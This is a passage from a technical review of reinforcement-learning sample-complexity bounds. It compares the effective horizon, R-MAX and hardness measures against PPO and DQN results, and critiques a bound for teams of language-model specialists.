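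This takes about H²·A^k·m steps. The **effective horizon**, E = k + log_A(m), combines k and m into one exponent, so the total is about H²·A^E. It uses the values of k and m that need the fewest samples to give GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

For a combination lock that gives a reward only for the complete sequence, E is about as large as H. If the lock instead gave one point at the end for each correct press, E would hardly grow with H, because a correct press would still score one point more on average than a wrong one, even if all later presses were random. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, E is at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ from the worst-case formula. Both learners needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

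The table compares the bounds on problems that the learner solved. A rank correlation of 1 means that the bound ranks the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty, and 0 means that its ranking does not help predict that order. The last two columns show the median factor between the bound and the measured count.

| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical factor, PPO | Typical factor, DQN |
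|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H·A^H/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time for random play to try every pair | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| R-MAX, SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon, H²A^E | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Measured count of the other learner | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

R-MAX's bound is the closest to the measured sample counts, but it is nearly useless for ranking problems by how many samples they need. It is small here because a deterministic problem requires only one try of each state-action pair. The effective horizon ranks the problems much better, though its estimates are still typically wrong by a factor of 31 or more. The sample count from running a different learner ranks them about as well as the effective horizon does and is much closer to the actual count.

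The effective horizon also predicted whether PPO and DQN would each succeed within five million steps, with 86% accuracy for both at the best cut-off. R-MAX's bound was 67% accurate for PPO and 77% for DQN, hardly better than the 61% and 75% from always predicting success.

This result tests R-MAX's bound against PPO and DQN, not against R-MAX itself. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, PPO and DQN explore largely at random. R-MAX seeks out the unknown, so there is little reason to expect its bound to track their performance. The result is a reason not to use a theorem about one algorithm to forecast the performance of another, which the comparison between Adapted R-MAX and MARCO also does.

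Predicting how a change in rewards would affect the sample count was harder. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards to guide the learner. The effective horizon's predicted changes in sample count had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning-window bound, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. R-MAX's bound ignores rewards, so it predicts no change. That prediction was typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, while the effective horizon's predictions were typically wrong by factors of 2.4 and 12.

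Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires the full table of the problem, and anyone who has that table can compute the best policy without learning. The measure also ignores generalisation between similar states.

### Random environments

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to problems with random outcomes. It used the same 155 problems but added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. GORP solved only 26 of these, because it learns a fixed sequence of actions and can't respond to chance events.

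The new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it fits a neural network to the results to estimate values in states it has never seen. It then improves those estimates by looking a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 problems, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the problems that both failed to solve.

On problems that both algorithms being compared solved, SQIRL's measured sample counts had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was only 0.48. These figures don't test the formula in SQIRL's theorem, because they only compare one algorithm's runs with another's. SQIRL also had an advantage, because the experimenters searched for its best settings on each problem. The results do support the explanation that standard learners succeed where random exploration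 and a little lookahead are enough.

### Measures of hardness

In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) compared three theoretical measures with the regret of a near-optimal learner that they tuned separately for each problem.

- **Diameter** is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route.
- **Environmental value norm** measures how much the value of the next state varies by chance.
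- **The sum of inverse gaps** adds up 1/gap over all suboptimal actions, where the gap is the reward lost by taking that action.

Conserva and Rauber distinguish the difficulty of reaching states from the difficulty of estimating what to do in them. The diameter captures only the difficulty of reaching states, and the value norm captures only part of the difficulty of estimation.

In the paper's main example, an agent moves around an empty grid. As its movements became less reliable, its regret rose. The diameter rose much faster than the regret, and the value norm fell when it should have risen. As the grid grew, regret increased more than proportionally to the number of states, while the diameter increased roughly proportionally and the value norm less than proportionally. The sum of inverse gaps also underestimated how much harder it became to reach states. The paper compares these trends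 in normalised graphs and gives no correlations in its main text, so its results can't be compared with those for the effective horizon.

Conserva and Rauber propose that future work aim for a "complete" measure of difficulty, one that ranks any two problems in the same order as the sample count or regret of a near-optimal learner. None of the measures they survey meets this standard. The closest combines the chance of reaching each state with the gaps between actions there, but it applies only to episodes of fixed length, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

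Their benchmark also shows that computing time, which sample-complexity bounds do not measure, can change how algorithms rank. In two groups of problems with episodes, posterior sampling did better than optimistic Q-learning, with average normalised regret of 0.30 and 0.35 compared with 0.81 and 0.83. In one group without episodes, it did worse than Q-learning, at 0.69 compared with 0.38. The version for problems without episodes needs so much computation that it often reached the ten-minute limit before completing a quarter of its steps.

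### The missing test for teams

These studies all concern a single agent that sees the state. No comparable study appears to exist for teams whose members see different things. The nearest evidence is a few trends within single problems, such as MCQ-alt's thresholds in Dec-Tiger.

Such a study would need the optimal value of each problem in a large set of team problems. Laidlaw and colleagues could compute the optimal values for their own problems from their tables because planning is easy for a single agent that sees the state. Planning in Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, so a set of test problems would have to be small or rely on upper bounds on those values from approximate planners.

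The effective horizon would not carry over directly either. If the prisoners in the riddle act at random, the light contains no information about who has visited, and nobody responds to it. Choosing the best action against such partners can't reveal a use for the switch, however accurate the estimates, because several prisoners have to change their policies together before the switch becomes useful.

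There are also theoretical obstacles. For a single agent, the decision-estimation coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on the samples needed for a whole class of problems. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) generalises it to several agents, finds extra gaps between the bounds, and proves that no "reasonable" measure can close them. The paper also shows that the multi-agent question is equivalent to a single-agent one in which the learner can't see its rewards.

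Measured results don't transfer well between cooperative tasks either. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and a football simulator may do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks.

### Bounds as guides to design

Strehl and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their bounds could be "too conservative for MDPs encountered in practice". They argued that the analysis was still useful because, for example, it led to new exploration methods and showed which assumptions about a problem would reduce the sample count.

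On this view a bound should at least point in the right direction. The earlier experiments provide some cases.

| What the theory suggests | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random exploration fails when useful data lie behind a long sequence of actions | MARCO failed the bridge task without its exploration policy |
| Learning shared movements once saves samples | QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-MAX |
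| MCQ-alt needs a higher threshold for longer episodes | True in Dec-Tiger, but in Recycling Robots the error fell at a fixed threshold |
| UCBVI should need fewer samples than R-MAX | It was no faster overall |
| Exploration bonuses should help on hard exploration games | They clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but not on six other Atari games |
| Recording the state should make learning easier | QMIX had the state and lost to world models without it on the hardest SMAC maps |

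The theory matched the experiments best where it identified a particular obstacle that was present in the experiment, as in the bridge task and QR-Max's errands. It matched them less well where it compared worst cases that the test problems may not have resembled. The Atari result is less surprising given that random play already reveals the best actions in two thirds of Laidlaw and colleagues' problems. This explanation was made after the fact and is based on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways.

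Dec-Tiger is a slightly stronger test because the theorem concerns the algorithm that was run. Going from three steps to four raises the formula's threshold by a factor of 8.4. The lowest tested threshold that worked rose by a factor of five, from 200 to 1,000. The agreement is only rough, since each true threshold could lie anywhere between that value and the next lower one tested. Going to five steps multiplies the formula's threshold by another 7.2, which would predict a working threshold of about 7,000, far above the highest that Banerjee and colleagues tried. A run at 7,000 would test that prediction, although a local optimum could still distort the result.

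Using upper bounds to rank algorithms is harder to defend. A smaller upper bound may only reflect a better proof. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, cuts R-MAX's original threshold about 3,000-fold in the ten-state problem without changing how the algorithm learns. Showing that one algorithm needs fewer samples than another in the worst case requires an upper bound for the first that is below a lower bound for the second.

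### A theory for teams of language models

The same problem affects recent theory about language models. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one model that writes a whole answer with K specialised models that each write one part in turn. They bound the number of training samples each arrangement needs, using d for the number of trainable parameters in the single model and dᵢ for the number in the i-th specialist. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds are:

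| Arrangement | Samples |
|---|---|
| One model | d/ε² |
| K specialists, independent parts | max(dᵢ)/ε² |
| K specialists, each part depends on earlier ones | K²·Σdᵢ/ε² |

If K specialists divide the parameters equally, the formulas reduce the number of samples by a factor of K for independent parts and increase it by a factor of K² for dependent ones. With four specialists, that means a quarter of the samples or 16 times as many. Su and Wu present this as a guide to when a team will learn more efficiently.

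If a designer treats dependent parts as independent, and this changes the reward by at most α, the bound is proportional to 1/(ε − 2α)². With ε = 0.1, the bound is 25 times as large at α = 0.04 as at α = 0. Once α reaches 0.05, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The penalty for dependent parts seems to come from the proof. The K specialists form one policy with Σdᵢ parameters, and this policy meets the conditions of Su and Wu's theorem for a single model. If the specialists are optimised jointly, that theorem gives a bound of about Σdᵢ/ε², without the K². The K-fold saving also comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the single model needs more samples.

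Su and Wu tested the predictions on an artificial regression task and, with a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The team of specialists learned faster than the single model when the parts were separate questions, but did worse when one specialist handled the reasoning and the next the solution. Both results were in the predicted direction, and the differences grew with the number of agents. In the artificial task, however, the specialists were trained one after another, so early mistakes could have carried forward and caused a penalty that joint training might avoid. The experiments did not check whether the sample counts changed by factors of K or K².

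The theory also leaves out most of what makes Dec-POMDPs difficult. It involves no hidden information, because each specialist sees the original question and everything written so far, and no exploration, because the training samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.
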